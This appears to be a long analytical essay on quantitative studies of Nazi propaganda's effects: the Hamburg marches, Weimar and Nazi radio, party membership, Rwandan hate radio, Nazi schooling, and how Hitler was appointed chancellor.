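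The organizers had to submit their routes to the police, and the documents survive. Caprettini and colleagues combined them with a city address book of 400,000 households and with election results from 622 precincts. For each precinct they calculated the share of households within 200 meters of a march. In simplified form, their model is

N(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + β × M(i) × Post(t) + controls

N is the Nazi vote share in precinct i at election t, or Hitler's share in the presidential elections. a(i) accounts for lasting differences between precincts, and b(t) for changes that affected the whole city. M is the share of households near the route, and Post is 1 for elections after the marches and 0 for earlier ones. β is the effect of the marches, measured as how much more the vote share rose in a precinct where everyone lived near the route than in one where nobody did.

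The estimate of β is 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% range of 0.5 to 1.6. The estimated gain along the route is almost 2 points when compared with the least exposed parts of the city. The gain was about the same in July 1932, November 1932 and March 1933, so it lasted more than ten months.

The two elections just before the marches were presidential, and those afterwards were parliamentary. If people near the route liked the party better than they liked Hitler, the Nazi vote there would have risen even without the marches. But the gain is still about 0.9 points when measured from the parliamentary election of 1930.

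The organizers also preferred wide streets, where marching columns looked more impressive, and people on wide streets may have differed from their neighbors. Caprettini and colleagues simulated 500 alternative sets of routes that also favored wide streets and calculated how likely each precinct was to see a march. Adjusting for that likelihood hardly changed the estimate, though it widened the range to between 0.2 and 1.8 points.

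The effect is real, I think it is fair to say, but it is small.

About a third of households in the average precinct lived within 200 meters of a march, so the marches directly added roughly 0.3 points to the Nazi vote in the city as a whole. That vote rose by 5.6 points on average between the elections before and after the marches. If everyone near the route saw a march, the persuasion rate was about 1.5%, much closer to the 1.0% that DellaVigna and Gentzkow report for mailed cards than to the 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing.

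This average combines different effects in different neighborhoods. The marches raised the number of precincts with a high Nazi vote, but they seem to have had the opposite effect below a vote share of about 29%. Among precincts where Hitler had won 15 to 20% in April, 44% of those off the march route rose above 20% in July, compared with 38% of those on it. Among precincts that started at 35 to 40%, 66% of those off the route passed 40%, compared with 77% on it. The evidence for gains in areas friendly to the Nazis is stronger than the evidence for backlash in hostile ones.

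The friendlier precincts had more shopkeepers and white-collar workers, and the hostile ones had more blue-collar workers and Communist voters. Caprettini and colleagues suggest that a disciplined march impressed middle-class people who were tired of disorder and had doubted that the Nazis could organize anything. Turnout did not change, so the party's extra votes probably came from people who would otherwise have voted for someone else. The marches seem to have won over voters who already leaned towards the Nazis, and there is little sign that they converted opponents.

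A third Nazi march, in February 1933, had no detectable effect. Hitler was chancellor by then, and voters had little left to learn about his party from a parade.

### How the effect may have spread

People who saw the marches could have influenced friends in other parts of the city. To find out which neighborhoods had close ties, Caprettini and colleagues used death records from the 1918 influenza epidemic. Flu spreads through personal contact, so if deaths in two neighborhoods rose and fell on the same days, their residents may have mixed more often. The Nazi vote rose more in precincts with stronger links to the march route, even those far from it. This indirect effect grew from about a third of the total effect in July 1932 to about half by November.

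This part of the study is ingenious, but the evidence that the marches' effect spread is weaker than the evidence for a direct effect along the route. The study had only about 3,000 flu deaths across more than 600 precincts. About 6% of precinct pairs passed the test for a link, but about 5% would pass by chance if no links existed, so many of the links may be accidental. The main measure also gives more weight to links with precincts where the Nazi vote rose after the marches. If linked precincts had similar residents, their votes might have risen together without anyone talking about a march. Caprettini and colleagues got similar results without this weighting, which partly eases the concern about it.

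### Whether the two studies conflict

Caprettini and colleagues argue that their results challenge the view that Nazi campaigning achieved little. They suggest that earlier researchers might have missed its effects because influence that spreads through friends also raises the vote in the places used for comparison, and because gains in some areas can cancel out losses in others.

Both explanations are possible, but the results may not conflict. A 10 km circle around a speech in central Hamburg would take in most of the city, so Selb and Munzert could not have seen differences between streets. Averaged over the whole city, the direct effect of the marches was about 0.3 points, and most of the ranges in Selb and Munzert's table are several points wide. Every speech Hitler gave could have had an effect as large as that of the Hamburg marches without it showing up in their data.

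People who disliked the Nazis could stay away from a speech, but they could not easily avoid a march under their windows. In Hamburg, living near one of Hitler's speeches did not produce the same split between friendly and hostile areas as the marches did.

The findings are also hard to reconcile on how long the effects lasted. Selb and Munzert suggest that the effect of a speech may fade quickly, which would explain why they found a gain only in the six-day April campaign. In Hamburg, the gain persisted through three elections. Perhaps marches leave a more lasting impression than speeches, or the April result was partly luck. Nobody has studied enough marches in enough cities to tell.

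Even on a generous reading, the Hamburg study gives little support to the theory that Hitler's speeches won him mass support. The vote there shifted because thousands of Nazi Party members marched through the streets in an orderly way.

### What local organization added

The Nazis held some 34,000 rallies, meetings and marches for the 1932 presidential election alone, according to Caprettini and colleagues. Hitler could attend only a tiny fraction of them. Local branches did most of the everyday campaigning and used local speakers, many of whom had learned public speaking through a party correspondence course, so a small-town branch could hold a meeting without waiting for a famous visitor.

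Some evidence suggests that these meetings helped. Selb and Munzert cite work by Dieter Ohr, who used police reports to count party events in the state of Hesse. Between the national election of 1930 and the state election of 1931, the Nazi vote grew more in communities where the party had held events. Hitler did not appear in any of these communities then, so his presence cannot explain the pattern. But local Nazis may have held more meetings where support was already growing, and Ohr's comparison addresses this problem less well than the newer studies do.

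The party also benefited from existing social ties. In *Bowling for Fascism*, Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) counted clubs and associations in 229 German towns and cities. Where the number per resident was one standard deviation above average, people joined the Nazi party at least 15% faster. A likely reason is that Nazis who belonged to a choir or sports club could recruit fellow members who already trusted them. However, the study measures party membership, and people in some towns may have been readier to join both clubs and parties.

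In *Hysteresis and Selection in the Rise of Fascism*, Bosshart, Deter and colleagues (2026) studied recruitment in much finer detail, using an AI model to read 16.3 million images of party membership cards covering about 11 million people. Around 95% of the variation in membership between municipalities was within counties, and 40% of municipalities had no recorded joiners. Neighboring villages with the same economic conditions and the same national leader could differ greatly in how many people joined.

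Part of the reason seems to be who joined first. Where a municipality had early members, more people from there joined later. The same was true within occupations and among people who shared a surname, which Bosshart and colleagues use as a sign of family ties. This fits the idea that people followed relatives and coworkers into the party, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that relatives and coworkers tend to make similar choices because they have similar views and interests.

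Members' own accounts point in a similar direction. In 1934 the sociologist Theodore Abel invited party members to explain in writing why they had joined, and offered prizes. Bosshart and colleagues had an AI model classify 580 of the replies:

| Reason for joining | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| National renewal or order | 63% |
| Social belonging | 53% |
| Anti-communism | 49% |
| Economic hardship | 29% |
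| Antisemitism | 26% |

Most writers gave more than one reason for joining. They were mostly early and committed members writing for a competition under a Nazi government, so they are a poor guide to ordinary voters. The classification had no category for hearing Hitler speak, so it cannot show how many writers would have named a speech as the reason they joined. Selb and Munzert note that many accounts from the time stress the importance of his campaign.

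These membership studies show how the party grew, but not whether another leader could have held it together. They are also less informative about the years before 1933 than their size suggests. The party had about 850,000 members in late 1932, and the first great rush to join came after the March 1933 election, when Hitler was already in power and membership could help a career. Much of the recruitment through families and workplaces therefore happened too late to explain how the Nazis won their votes.

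## How radio moved votes, and who controlled it

Before 1933 Hitler relied on halls, stadiums and marches partly because the government kept him off the radio. He made his first broadcast only after becoming chancellor. Radio is a useful test of persuasion because German stations reversed their message about the Nazis within a few years, and reception varied widely across the country. Adena and colleagues used both facts to estimate how broadcasts affected the Nazi vote.

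German stations began regular broadcasts in 1923 and 1924, mostly of concerts, plays, lectures, weather and sports. A 1926 regulation forbade political content, but in 1929 the government used radio to campaign against the referendum on the Young Plan. From then on, stations carried more and more political news and speeches favoring the government of the day. Hitler gained control of the stations when he became chancellor on 30 January 1933.

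| Campaign | Who spoke on the radio |
|---|---|
| May 1928 | Nobody (stations carried no campaign content) |
| September 1930 | All major parties except the Nazis and Communists |
| Spring 1932 (presidential) | Only Hindenburg |
| July 1932 | Government representatives 16 times, Nazis 3 times, other opposition parties except the Communists |
| November 1932 | Papen 9 times, other government representatives 8 times, Nazis never |
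| March 1933 | Nazis 28 times, including 16 speeches by Hitler; their coalition partner, the DNVP, 12 times; no other party |

Nazi politicians spoke on the radio only four times from 1923 until Hitler took office. Three of those broadcasts came in the summer of 1932, while Papen was seeking closer ties with the Nazi Party.

### How signal strength stands in for listening

The share of households with a radio subscription in the average district rose from about 19% in April 1931 to about 26% in April 1933. A subscription cost 2 marks a month, roughly two hours' pay for a skilled worker, so subscribers were not representative of voters. Adena and colleagues therefore relied on predicted signal strength in about 950 districts instead of subscriptions alone.

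This works only if a better signal led more people to listen. In 1930, a signal one standard deviation stronger went with 2.8 percentage points more subscribing households, after adjusting for other differences between districts. The relationship is S-shaped, because a slightly better signal makes no difference where reception is hopeless or already good. Adena and colleagues used this curve to turn signal strength into a predicted subscription rate for each district. In simplified form, their main model is

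V(i,t) = d(i) + e(t) + β × S(t) × R(i,t) + controls

V is the Nazi share of the vote in district i at election t, and d(i) and e(t) adjust for place and time as in the Hamburg model. R is the predicted subscription rate. S is the direction of the broadcasts' slant, set to 0 in 1928, −1 in the elections of 1930 and 1932, and +1 in March 1933. S leaves out the strength of the slant because the surviving data on programs are too crude to measure it.

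β should be positive if radio persuaded people in the direction of its slant, and the estimate is 0.123 (standard error 0.027). So where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 points higher (one standard deviation of the actual rates in 1932), the Nazi vote was about 1 point lower while broadcasts opposed the party and about 1 point higher once they supported it.

### What the votes show

Adena and colleagues also estimate the effect of each change in content separately. Without radio, they estimate, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, 4.1 points more than they did, and 41.0% in March 1933, 2.9 points less than they did. The published standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.5 to 6.7 points for the 1930 effect and −0.3 to 6.0 for the 1933 effect, so the evidence that radio hurt the Nazis in 1930 is stronger than the evidence that it helped them in 1933.

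Both figures are for a Germany with no radio, and the data include nothing close to that. In 1930 the predicted subscription rate was 19% in the average district and 15% in the worst-served one. Lowering the average district's rate to that of the worst-served would have added only 0.8 points to the Nazi vote. The same change in 1933 would have reduced the vote by 0.3 points. The rest of the 4.1 and 2.9 points depends on assuming that the relationship between subscriptions and votes stays the same down to zero subscriptions.

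Other votes from the period mostly point the same way. Support for the 1929 referendum was about 2 points lower where the predicted subscription rate was 8.2 points higher. In the 1932 presidential election, radio seems to have helped Hindenburg and hurt Hitler, but only one of the four estimates is statistically significant.

One further estimate of radio's effect looks too large. Adena and colleagues used changes in the signal to predict changes in subscriptions between 1931 and 1932, and found that each additional percentage point of subscribers lowered the Nazi vote by 2.1 points. For that to be true, each new subscription would have had to turn several voters away from the party. The estimate is imprecise, and it suggests that this version of the method can exaggerate radio's influence.

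The 1933 result is also ambiguous, because broadcasts against the Nazis stopped at the same time as broadcasts for them began. If the effect of the earlier broadcasts faded quickly, the Nazi vote would have recovered in places with good reception even if Hitler's radio speeches persuaded nobody. The estimated gain in 1933 is smaller than the estimated loss in 1930, so this recovery could account for the whole gain.

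### What the placebo tests rule out

Germany is too flat for hills alone to create enough variation in reception, so Adena and colleagues had to rely partly on distance from the transmitters, most of which were near big cities. They adjusted for population, distance to the nearest big city, religion, occupation, unemployment and votes in 1924, and compared districts within the same region. Also adjusting for the number of newspapers, cinemas or Hitler speeches in each district hardly changed the results.

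For their placebo tests, Adena and colleagues compared signal strength between 1928 and 1933 with results from elections between 1920 and 1928. About 4 of the 120 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 6 expected by chance. Signal strength had no significant relationship with the Nazi vote in 1928. One of the few significant results was that the far right had been slightly weaker in 1924 in places with a strong signal in 1933, which is one reason to adjust for the 1924 vote.

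These tests can't detect a difference that first appeared in 1929, and the Depression began at almost the same time as political broadcasting. King and colleagues found that the unemployed turned to the Communists more than to the Nazis, so if unemployment rose more in places with better radio access, the Nazis would have grown more slowly there even without radio. Adjusting for unemployment and occupation reduces this problem, but the unemployment figures date from 1933 and may not capture how the slump developed.

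The change in direction between 1930 and 1933 is better evidence than either result alone. It appears even when Adena and colleagues hold each district's signal at its 1928 level, so the growth of the network does not explain it. To explain this reversal, a fixed feature of places with better reception, such as being more urban, would have had to hold the Nazis back in 1930 and help them in 1933. That is possible, since the Nazis would have had more voters left to win where they had grown slowly, but the change in what people heard is a more natural explanation.

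The 1933 estimate also depends more on statistical adjustments. Without them, signal strength had almost no relationship with the Nazi gain that year. A clear relationship appears only after adjusting for population, city status and other characteristics. The 1930 estimate is negative with or without the adjustments, although it is not statistically significant in some versions.

### New party members

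In a sample of Nazi party membership cards covering 613 districts, radio access had no clear relationship with how many people joined between January 1932 and January 1933. From February to May 1933, when the Nazis controlled the stations, more people joined where the signal was better.

Adena and colleagues put the share of new members persuaded by radio at 58%, but their published coefficient seems to imply about 37%. It suggests that 58% more people joined than would have without radio, and that increase is about 37% of everyone who joined. The standard error is large enough that the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to over half. Like the vote estimates, these figures assume that the relationship holds down to zero radio.

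Joining the party does not show that someone had come to believe in Nazism. By the spring of 1933 membership could help a career, and listeners heard on the radio every day that the party was in charge. Some of them probably joined more to align themselves with the party in power than because the broadcasts had changed their beliefs. There are several possible explanations for why radio had no effect on joining in 1932. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who joined then were mostly committed supporters whom political news on the radio could not put off.

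### Two persuasion rates

Adena and colleagues estimate that the radio message "do not vote for the extremist parties" had a persuasion rate of 36.8% in September 1930, compared with 9.8% for "vote for the Nazis" in March 1933. By these estimates, the Weimar Republic's unglamorous political programming was nearly four times as persuasive as the Nazi campaign, which included 16 speeches by Hitler.

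Both rates assume that four voters listened to each subscribed radio. Nobody knows the true number, since families and neighbors often listened together and some people avoided the fee. The choice makes a large difference to the rates:

| Voters listening per subscription | Persuasion rate, September 1930 | Persuasion rate, March 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.6% | 19.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 13.1% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 9.8% |
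| 5 | 29.4% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 24.5% | 6.5% |
| 7 | 21.0% | 5.6% |

The ratio between the two rates stays the same as long as each radio had a similar number of listeners in both years. For the rates to be equal, each radio would have needed nearly four times as many listeners in 1930 as in 1933, which is hard to believe.

The comparison has other problems. The two messages called for different actions, and a voter could follow the first by choosing any moderate party or staying at home. Research on other campaigns also suggests that it is easier to put people off a party than to win them over to one. Adena and colleagues cite a persuasion rate of 65% for an independent Russian television channel that urged viewers in 1999 not to vote for the government party, compared with 12% for Fox News in the United States.

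The rates also have different denominators, because they exclude people who would have done what the broadcasters wanted anyway. In 1930 that left the minority who would otherwise have voted for the Nazis or the Communists, and in 1933 it left the majority who would otherwise not have voted for the Nazis. If a broadcast reaches everyone and changes the votes of 3 people in every 100, its persuasion rate is 10% if the denominator includes 30 of them, but only 5% if it includes 60. Part of the gap between 36.8% and 9.8% therefore comes from the different denominators. The estimated effects on the vote, 4.1 and 2.9 points, are much closer together.

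Adena and colleagues offer two more reasons for the low rate in 1933. The Nazi campaign lasted only five weeks, less than the one in 1930, and it mainly targeted poor workers with little education, who seldom owned radios. The persuasion rate accounts for how many people listened, but not for whether they were the intended audience. The Nazis had also won over a third of voters by then, so the rest were probably harder to persuade than the undecided voters of 1930.

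Radio's effect in 1933 was larger in districts with more farm workers, self-employed people and people working in a relative's business. The Nazis were already doing well among these groups, so the broadcasts seem to have worked best on people with some prior leaning towards the party, which is consistent with activation.

When Hitler had a near-monopoly of the airwaves, the measured effect was within the range that researchers have found for ordinary modern media, and perhaps below it. This is evidence against the idea that his voice had an exceptional power over anyone who heard it. Given the cautions above, though, the persuasion rates don't show that moderate politicians were better speakers than he was.

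### Terror as a rival explanation

During the campaign for the March 1933 election, the Nazis banned Communist and Social Democratic newspapers and attacked Social Democratic meetings. After the Reichstag fire in February, an emergency decree suspended most civil liberties, and police arrested Communist leaders. This repression could have raised the Nazi vote by frightening opponents or preventing them from campaigning.

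The Nazi vote share rose by 10.8 percentage points between November 1932 and March 1933. Even if the estimate of radio's effect is taken at face value, radio accounts for only about a quarter of that rise. Terror and Hitler's new standing as chancellor probably explain some of the rest, but how much each contributed is unknown because both affected the whole country.

Terror less easily explains why the Nazis gained more in places with better radio reception, because repression would have had to be heavier there too, even among districts of similar size, location and past voting. It may have been somewhat heavier, since the left's newspapers and organizations were strongest in cities. Adena and colleagues adjusted for the number of newspapers that existed in 1932, but not for how many the Nazis later closed or for local violence.

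If terror raised the Nazi vote more in places with good reception, the true effect of the broadcasts was smaller than 2.9 points and their persuasion rate lower than 9.8%. The contrast with 1930 would then be even greater. The 1930 result doesn't have this problem, because the Nazis did not yet control the police or the press.

The broadcasts and the terror may also have reinforced each other. A listener who heard Hitler speak as chancellor, when parties outside his coalition were no longer on the air, could conclude that opposition was pointless or dangerous. The secret ballot should have limited that effect, but people may have doubted that it would stay secret. Data on signal strength can't distinguish voters who found Hitler convincing from those who understood that he had won.

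### Control of the stations

The Nazis became the largest party in parliament while radio was being used against them, and Hitler gained control of the stations only because Hindenburg made him chancellor. This order of events contradicts Joseph Goebbels, then propaganda minister, who claimed in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Unlike Charles Coughlin, who built his American following on the air, Hitler already had a mass following when he first spoke from a radio studio.

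Hostile broadcasts did not stop the Nazis either. Adena and colleagues write that access to radio slowed the growth of the party's popularity, but it still won 37.3% of the vote in July 1932. Another four points in 1930 would have brought the Nazis close to the Social Democrats, who won 24.5%, and might have given Hitler a stronger position in negotiations over the government.

Adena and colleagues conclude that keeping extremists off the air can help protect a fragile democracy. Their results are consistent with this, but they can't show that the exclusion itself caused the effect in 1930. The government kept the Nazis off the air while broadcasting against them, so either policy, or both, may have been responsible.

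State control also did harm that the vote estimates don't measure. In the second half of 1932, Papen's government centralized the regional broadcasters and put them under the Interior Ministry. It also ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour" for ministers' speeches. When Hitler's government came to power a few months later, it took over a network already set up to broadcast whatever ministers wanted to say.

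## Whether propaganda created antisemitism or activated it

After March 1933, Germans could no longer vote freely against Hitler, so election results can't show how years of Nazi broadcasting affected public opinion. Adena and colleagues instead counted deportations of Jews before 1942, readers' letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer* from 1935 to 1938, and attacks on synagogues in November 1938. They compared these counts across about 1,300 cities where radio signals varied in strength.

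Adena and colleagues use deportations as a measure of opinion, even though the state carried them out, because most Gestapo cases against Jews began when a neighbor denounced someone. By late 1941, however, the government was deporting whole communities, so the letters are a better measure of what ordinary people chose to do.

Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, there were 21% more deportations and 22% more letters. The signal had no clear effect on attacks on synagogues, perhaps because party officials organized them. Readers in the average city sent 1.76 letters over four years, and the stronger signal added 0.38, or about two letters for every five cities. The letter writers were a tiny minority, and the broadcasts may have made them bolder without making them hate Jews more.

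### Where the broadcasts worked and where they backfired

If the broadcasts converted people, they should have worked even in places with little history of antisemitism. Adena and colleagues measured that history using the massacres of Jews during the Black Death (1348 to 1350). This measure makes sense only for the roughly 300 cities known to have had a Jewish community at the time. The table shows the estimated effect of a signal one standard deviation stronger.

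| Cities | Deportations | Letters to *Der Stürmer* |
|---|---|---|
| All cities | +21% | +22% |
| Medieval Jewish community, pogrom in 1349 | about +14% | about +17% |
| Medieval Jewish community, no pogrom | −28% | −45% |

The middle row is calculated from the published coefficients and differs from the text of Adena and colleagues, who put the effect in cities with pogroms at 2.6 to 3.8 times the average. They seem to have used the difference in effect between cities with and without pogroms instead of the effect in cities with pogroms. For deportations, the coefficient is −0.035 in cities without a pogrom and the difference is 0.049, so the effect in cities with a pogrom is 0.014. The average for all cities is 0.019.

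So radio had a fairly ordinary effect in cities with a medieval pogrom, not an unusually strong one, and the opposite effect in cities that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom. Both groups are below the average for all cities, which suggests that the broadcasts had more effect in the thousand or so cities with no known medieval Jewish community. Medieval pogroms can't be used to judge how antisemitic those cities were.

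Two other measures do cover them. Adena and colleagues estimate that the effect was about twice as large where the far-right list that included the Nazis had done well in 1924, and also about twice as large where land ownership had been very unequal in 1895, which they treat as a sign of economic discontent. In the quarter of cities that scored lowest on either measure, the broadcasts typically had no effect. This looks like activation, and the land result suggests that a grievance, as well as an old prejudice, could make people receptive.

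The evidence for backlash is weaker. The fall in letters is statistically clear, but the fall in deportations is only marginally significant, and backlash hardly appears when Adena and colleagues use the 1924 vote or land ownership instead of pogroms. Still, signal strength was not clearly related to crime before 1920 or to attacks on Jews in the 1920s, so cities with good reception do not seem to have been more peaceful to begin with.

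If the backlash is real, some listeners must have reacted to the content, so coordination cannot be the whole explanation. But the increases elsewhere could have come mainly from people who already hated Jews and now felt safe to act. Deportations could instead have fallen because Jews heard the same broadcasts and, in friendlier cities, found more help to hide or leave.

### From the Black Death to the 1920s

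Voigtländer and Voth's *Persecution Perpetuated* offers evidence that a massacre in 1349 can reveal something about a city's attitudes toward Jews in the 1930s. The study covers 325 places with a documented medieval Jewish community. When the plague arrived, Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and many towns murdered their Jewish residents. In Basel, townspeople forced the council to swear that it would burn the Jews, then burned about 600 of them in a wooden house built for the purpose.

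Attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely in places where such a pogrom had occurred. The Nazi vote there in 1928 was 1.5 times as high, and these places later had more deportations, more attacks on synagogues and more letters to *Der Stürmer*. The Nazis did not yet control any radio station or school in the 1920s, so Nazi state propaganda cannot have created the differences found in that decade.

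Voigtländer and Voth suggest that parents passed hostility on to their children in small towns where few outsiders settled. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its 1337 attack on the Jews every year until 1968. The link between medieval and modern violence was weaker in trading cities and in towns that grew quickly after 1750, which is consistent with newcomers diluting local traditions.

Studies that link events centuries apart should be read with caution. Neighboring towns tend to resemble each other, so 325 towns provide less evidence than 325 independent cases would. A pogrom may also reflect a weak town council as much as unusual hatred. In Strasbourg, the council tried to protect the Jews until a mob led by the butchers' and tanners' guilds deposed it. Voigtländer and Voth found that adjusting for economic and geographic differences did not affect the link, but they accept that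 this is not conclusive. They also can't distinguish antisemitism from a general hatred of minorities, because Jews were Germany's largest minority in both periods.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Radio in the Rwandan genocide of 1994 is a better test of coordination, because people who kill in groups depend on each other. After the president was assassinated that April, extremists from the Hutu majority took over the government. By July, soldiers, militias and civilians had killed between 500,000 and a million people, mostly members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them, and made clear that the authorities would not punish anyone who did.

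Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared nearby villages that differed in reception because hills blocked the signal to some. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted. Villages with full RTLM coverage had 62 to 69% more prosecutions than villages with none. Reception of the state station, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, made no difference. He attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

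The effect was proportionally larger for militia violence. By his estimates, RTLM accounted for 22,000 of the 77,000 people prosecuted for organized violence (29%) and about 29,000 of the 433,000 prosecuted for individual violence (7%). He attributes about 16,000 of the 22,000 to good reception in other villages within 10 km. Militia violence also rose sharply only once a large share of a village had coverage. Both patterns are consistent with coordination, although news and beliefs may also have spread by word of mouth.

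Yanagizawa-Drott calls the effect within a village "persuasion", a word he uses broadly enough to include learning that killers would go free, that they could loot Tutsi property, and that Hutus who refused to take part might be killed themselves. A listener could respond to all of this without thinking worse of Tutsis, so much of what he calls persuasion is coordination under the definitions used here.

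In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus doubts that radio drove the Rwandan genocide at all. He points out that killing began early in many areas that the station RTLM probably did not reach. Most of the killing was over by mid-May, while most of the surviving inflammatory broadcasts date from later. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. When asked whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% of those who answered said it had not, and nobody named it as their main reason. Most had joined after an official, a local leader or a group of violent men recruited them in person.

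Convicts may lie, but blaming the radio would have been an easy excuse, which makes their answers more believable. Some said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities, not for people like them. Straus concludes that RTLM had a marginal effect, by coordinating elites, showing who held power and encouraging some of the most violent men.

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. If RTLM caused 10% of participation, then 90% had other causes, and RTLM could have produced the spillovers between villages by influencing a few local organizers. The 10% figure is less certain. FIRE, an American free-speech organization, has publicized a critique of studies that rely on where people could receive a station, because people who could receive it may not have listened. Neither researcher could measure whether RTLM made its listeners hate Tutsis. Perpetrators who listened to it held more hostile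 views, but they may have chosen the station because they already held those views.

### Mercier's argument and Nazi schools

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that propaganda rarely converts anyone. In his view, people check new claims against what they already believe and reject those that don't fit, unless they hear good arguments or have reason to trust the source. Demagogues therefore succeed mostly by telling people what they are already inclined to accept. Many who repeat propaganda do so because it is useful or safe.

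The evidence from German and Rwandan radio fits this well. German children are the hardest case for Mercier. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) used surveys that asked people about Jews in 1996 and 2006, more than half a century after the Nazi regime fell. It counted respondents as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to all three questions asked only about Jews, such as whether Jews had too much influence in the world.

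About 4% of all respondents met this definition, compared with about 10% of those born in the 1930s. That was more than double the share among people born in the decade before or after. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet the definition, or 3.9 points when compared only with other people born before 1950. Their average attitudes were also more antisemitic, by 0.35 points on a seven-point scale (about 0.3 standard deviations).

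The 5.8 points correspond to a persuasion rate of only about 6%. But that rate is for extreme views that people still held some 50 or 60 years later, long after the state had stopped promoting them. No campaign speech discussed so far has been shown to have an effect that lasted nearly as long.

Antisemitism by birth year does not perfectly match exposure to Nazi schooling. A child born in 1930 could have spent about nine years in Nazi schools, but one born in 1939 was only six when the war ended. People born in the 1920s also had plenty of exposure, but the men were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died in the war. As evidence, they report that fewer men of that age from places with more antisemitic activity survived the war, and that women born in the 1920s were unusually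 likely to be committed antisemites.

Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, and comparing generations can't fully separate the effects of these experiences from those of school. Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and the Hitler Youth partly by elimination, because antisemitism among people who grew up under the regime did not increase more in towns with more radio subscribers, cinema seats or Nazi party members per person. Schools and the Hitler Youth reached children everywhere, so there are no towns without them to compare.

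Their radio result does not necessarily contradict that of Adena and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Radio could have encouraged adults to write hostile letters in 1937 without affecting what their children believed in 1996.

Existing prejudice made a large difference here too. Voigtländer and Voth compared the survey answers with votes for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Being born in the 1930s added about 4 percentage points to the share of committed antisemites where those parties had won no votes, and about 8 where they had won 10%. Voth told the *Jerusalem Post* that indoctrination "has to be compatible to something people already believe" (Sokol, 2015).

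His own results suggest a less strict conclusion, because the increase was substantial even in places with no antisemitic vote. Some of those places had no antisemitic candidate to vote for, but the results are similar when Voigtländer and Voth leave them out. This is the best evidence here that propaganda can create hatred instead of only activating it. It is weaker evidence against Mercier's view that propaganda rarely does so, because even among people born in the 1930s, about nine in ten were not committed antisemites.

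Mercier's account may also explain why children were different. A six-year-old has few beliefs about Jews to check a lesson against and good reason to trust a teacher. "Conversion" may not be quite the right word, since most of these children had no earlier view to give up.

Nazi schools also had far more time to persuade their audience than any speaker did. Teachers worked racial ideology into every subject, and children heard more of it in the Hitler Youth, which they had to join. Race took up 45 of the 105 pages in its official handbook. An adult at one of Hitler's rallies in 1932 listened for an evening, usually by choice, and could read a newspaper that opposed him the next morning. Children under the regime had almost no source of opposing views except their families. Alfons Heck, who rose to a high rank in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that his generation "never had a chance" unless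 their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few were.

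## How elite bargains put Mussolini and Hitler in office

Hitler could put Nazi ideology into schools and onto the radio only because he was chancellor, an office he gained by appointment rather than election. President Hindenburg named him chancellor on 30 January 1933, after months of private negotiation among a small circle of politicians and advisers. Mussolini had become prime minister of Italy in a similar way ten years earlier, after the king declined to use the army against him.

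### Why one man's opinion mattered so much

Under the Weimar constitution, the president could appoint the chancellor, dissolve the Reichstag, and make law by emergency decree. A majority of the Reichstag could cancel a decree or vote the government out, and a dissolution required new elections within sixty days. Until 1930, President Hindenburg mostly appointed chancellors whom a majority would accept. That year the governing parties fell out over how to pay for unemployment benefits, and his military advisers persuaded him to choose chancellors himself and keep the left out of office. From then on, nearly all national laws were presidential decrees, according to Turner (1996), in *A treinta días del poder*, the Spanish edition of *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*.

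A chancellor now needed Hindenburg's confidence more than parliament's. Hindenburg turned 85 in 1932. Turner describes him as slow but lucid, and says he had relied on other people's advice throughout his career. Anyone who wanted to be chancellor therefore had to win over Hindenburg or the few people he listened to.

The most important of them in 1932 was Kurt von Schleicher, a general who handled the army's political affairs. According to The New York Review of Books, he wanted that spring to remove Brüning as chancellor and use Hitler's popularity to make the constitution more authoritarian. He chose Franz von Papen, a little-known aristocrat, to replace Brüning. In a memoir quoted by Alpha History, Papen recalled Schleicher telling him that a deal with Hitler was already in place. The Nazis would tolerate the new government if it lifted the ban on their stormtroopers and dissolved the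 Reichstag.

Papen did both. The Nazis then became the largest party in the July 1932 election, and Hitler broke the deal by demanding the chancellorship.

### Hindenburg refuses Hitler twice

Papen offered Hitler the post of vice-chancellor, with some ministries for other Nazis. In the transcript of his Nuremberg trial, published by Harvard Law School, Papen says he also offered to step down within months, once Hindenburg had come to trust Hitler. But Hitler wanted the chancellorship at once.

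On 13 August, Hitler asked Hindenburg for complete leadership of the government and the state. According to *Otto Meissner's Minutes of the Second Meeting between Hitler and Hindenburg*, written by the head of the president's office, Hindenburg answered with a "clear, unyielding No". He said he could not justify giving all power to one party, especially one so biased against people who disagreed with it. The conversation lasted about twenty minutes. Hindenburg's office then gave the press its own version, which made Hitler look greedy for power. The Spectator's *Hindenburg and Hitler* (1932) reported that Hitler seemed to have demanded the position Mussolini had obtained after the March on Rome.

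Hindenburg was not defending democracy, since two weeks later he secretly agreed to let Papen dissolve the new Reichstag and postpone elections beyond the constitution's sixty-day limit. Papen backed down in September, when the Reichstag voted against him by 512 to 42, and called an election for November.

The Nazis lost 34 of their 230 seats in that election. Turner thinks some of their voters left because Hitler had not gained office, while others disliked the stormtroopers' violence or the party's attacks on Hindenburg. If so, the failed negotiations of August were one reason the party lost votes.

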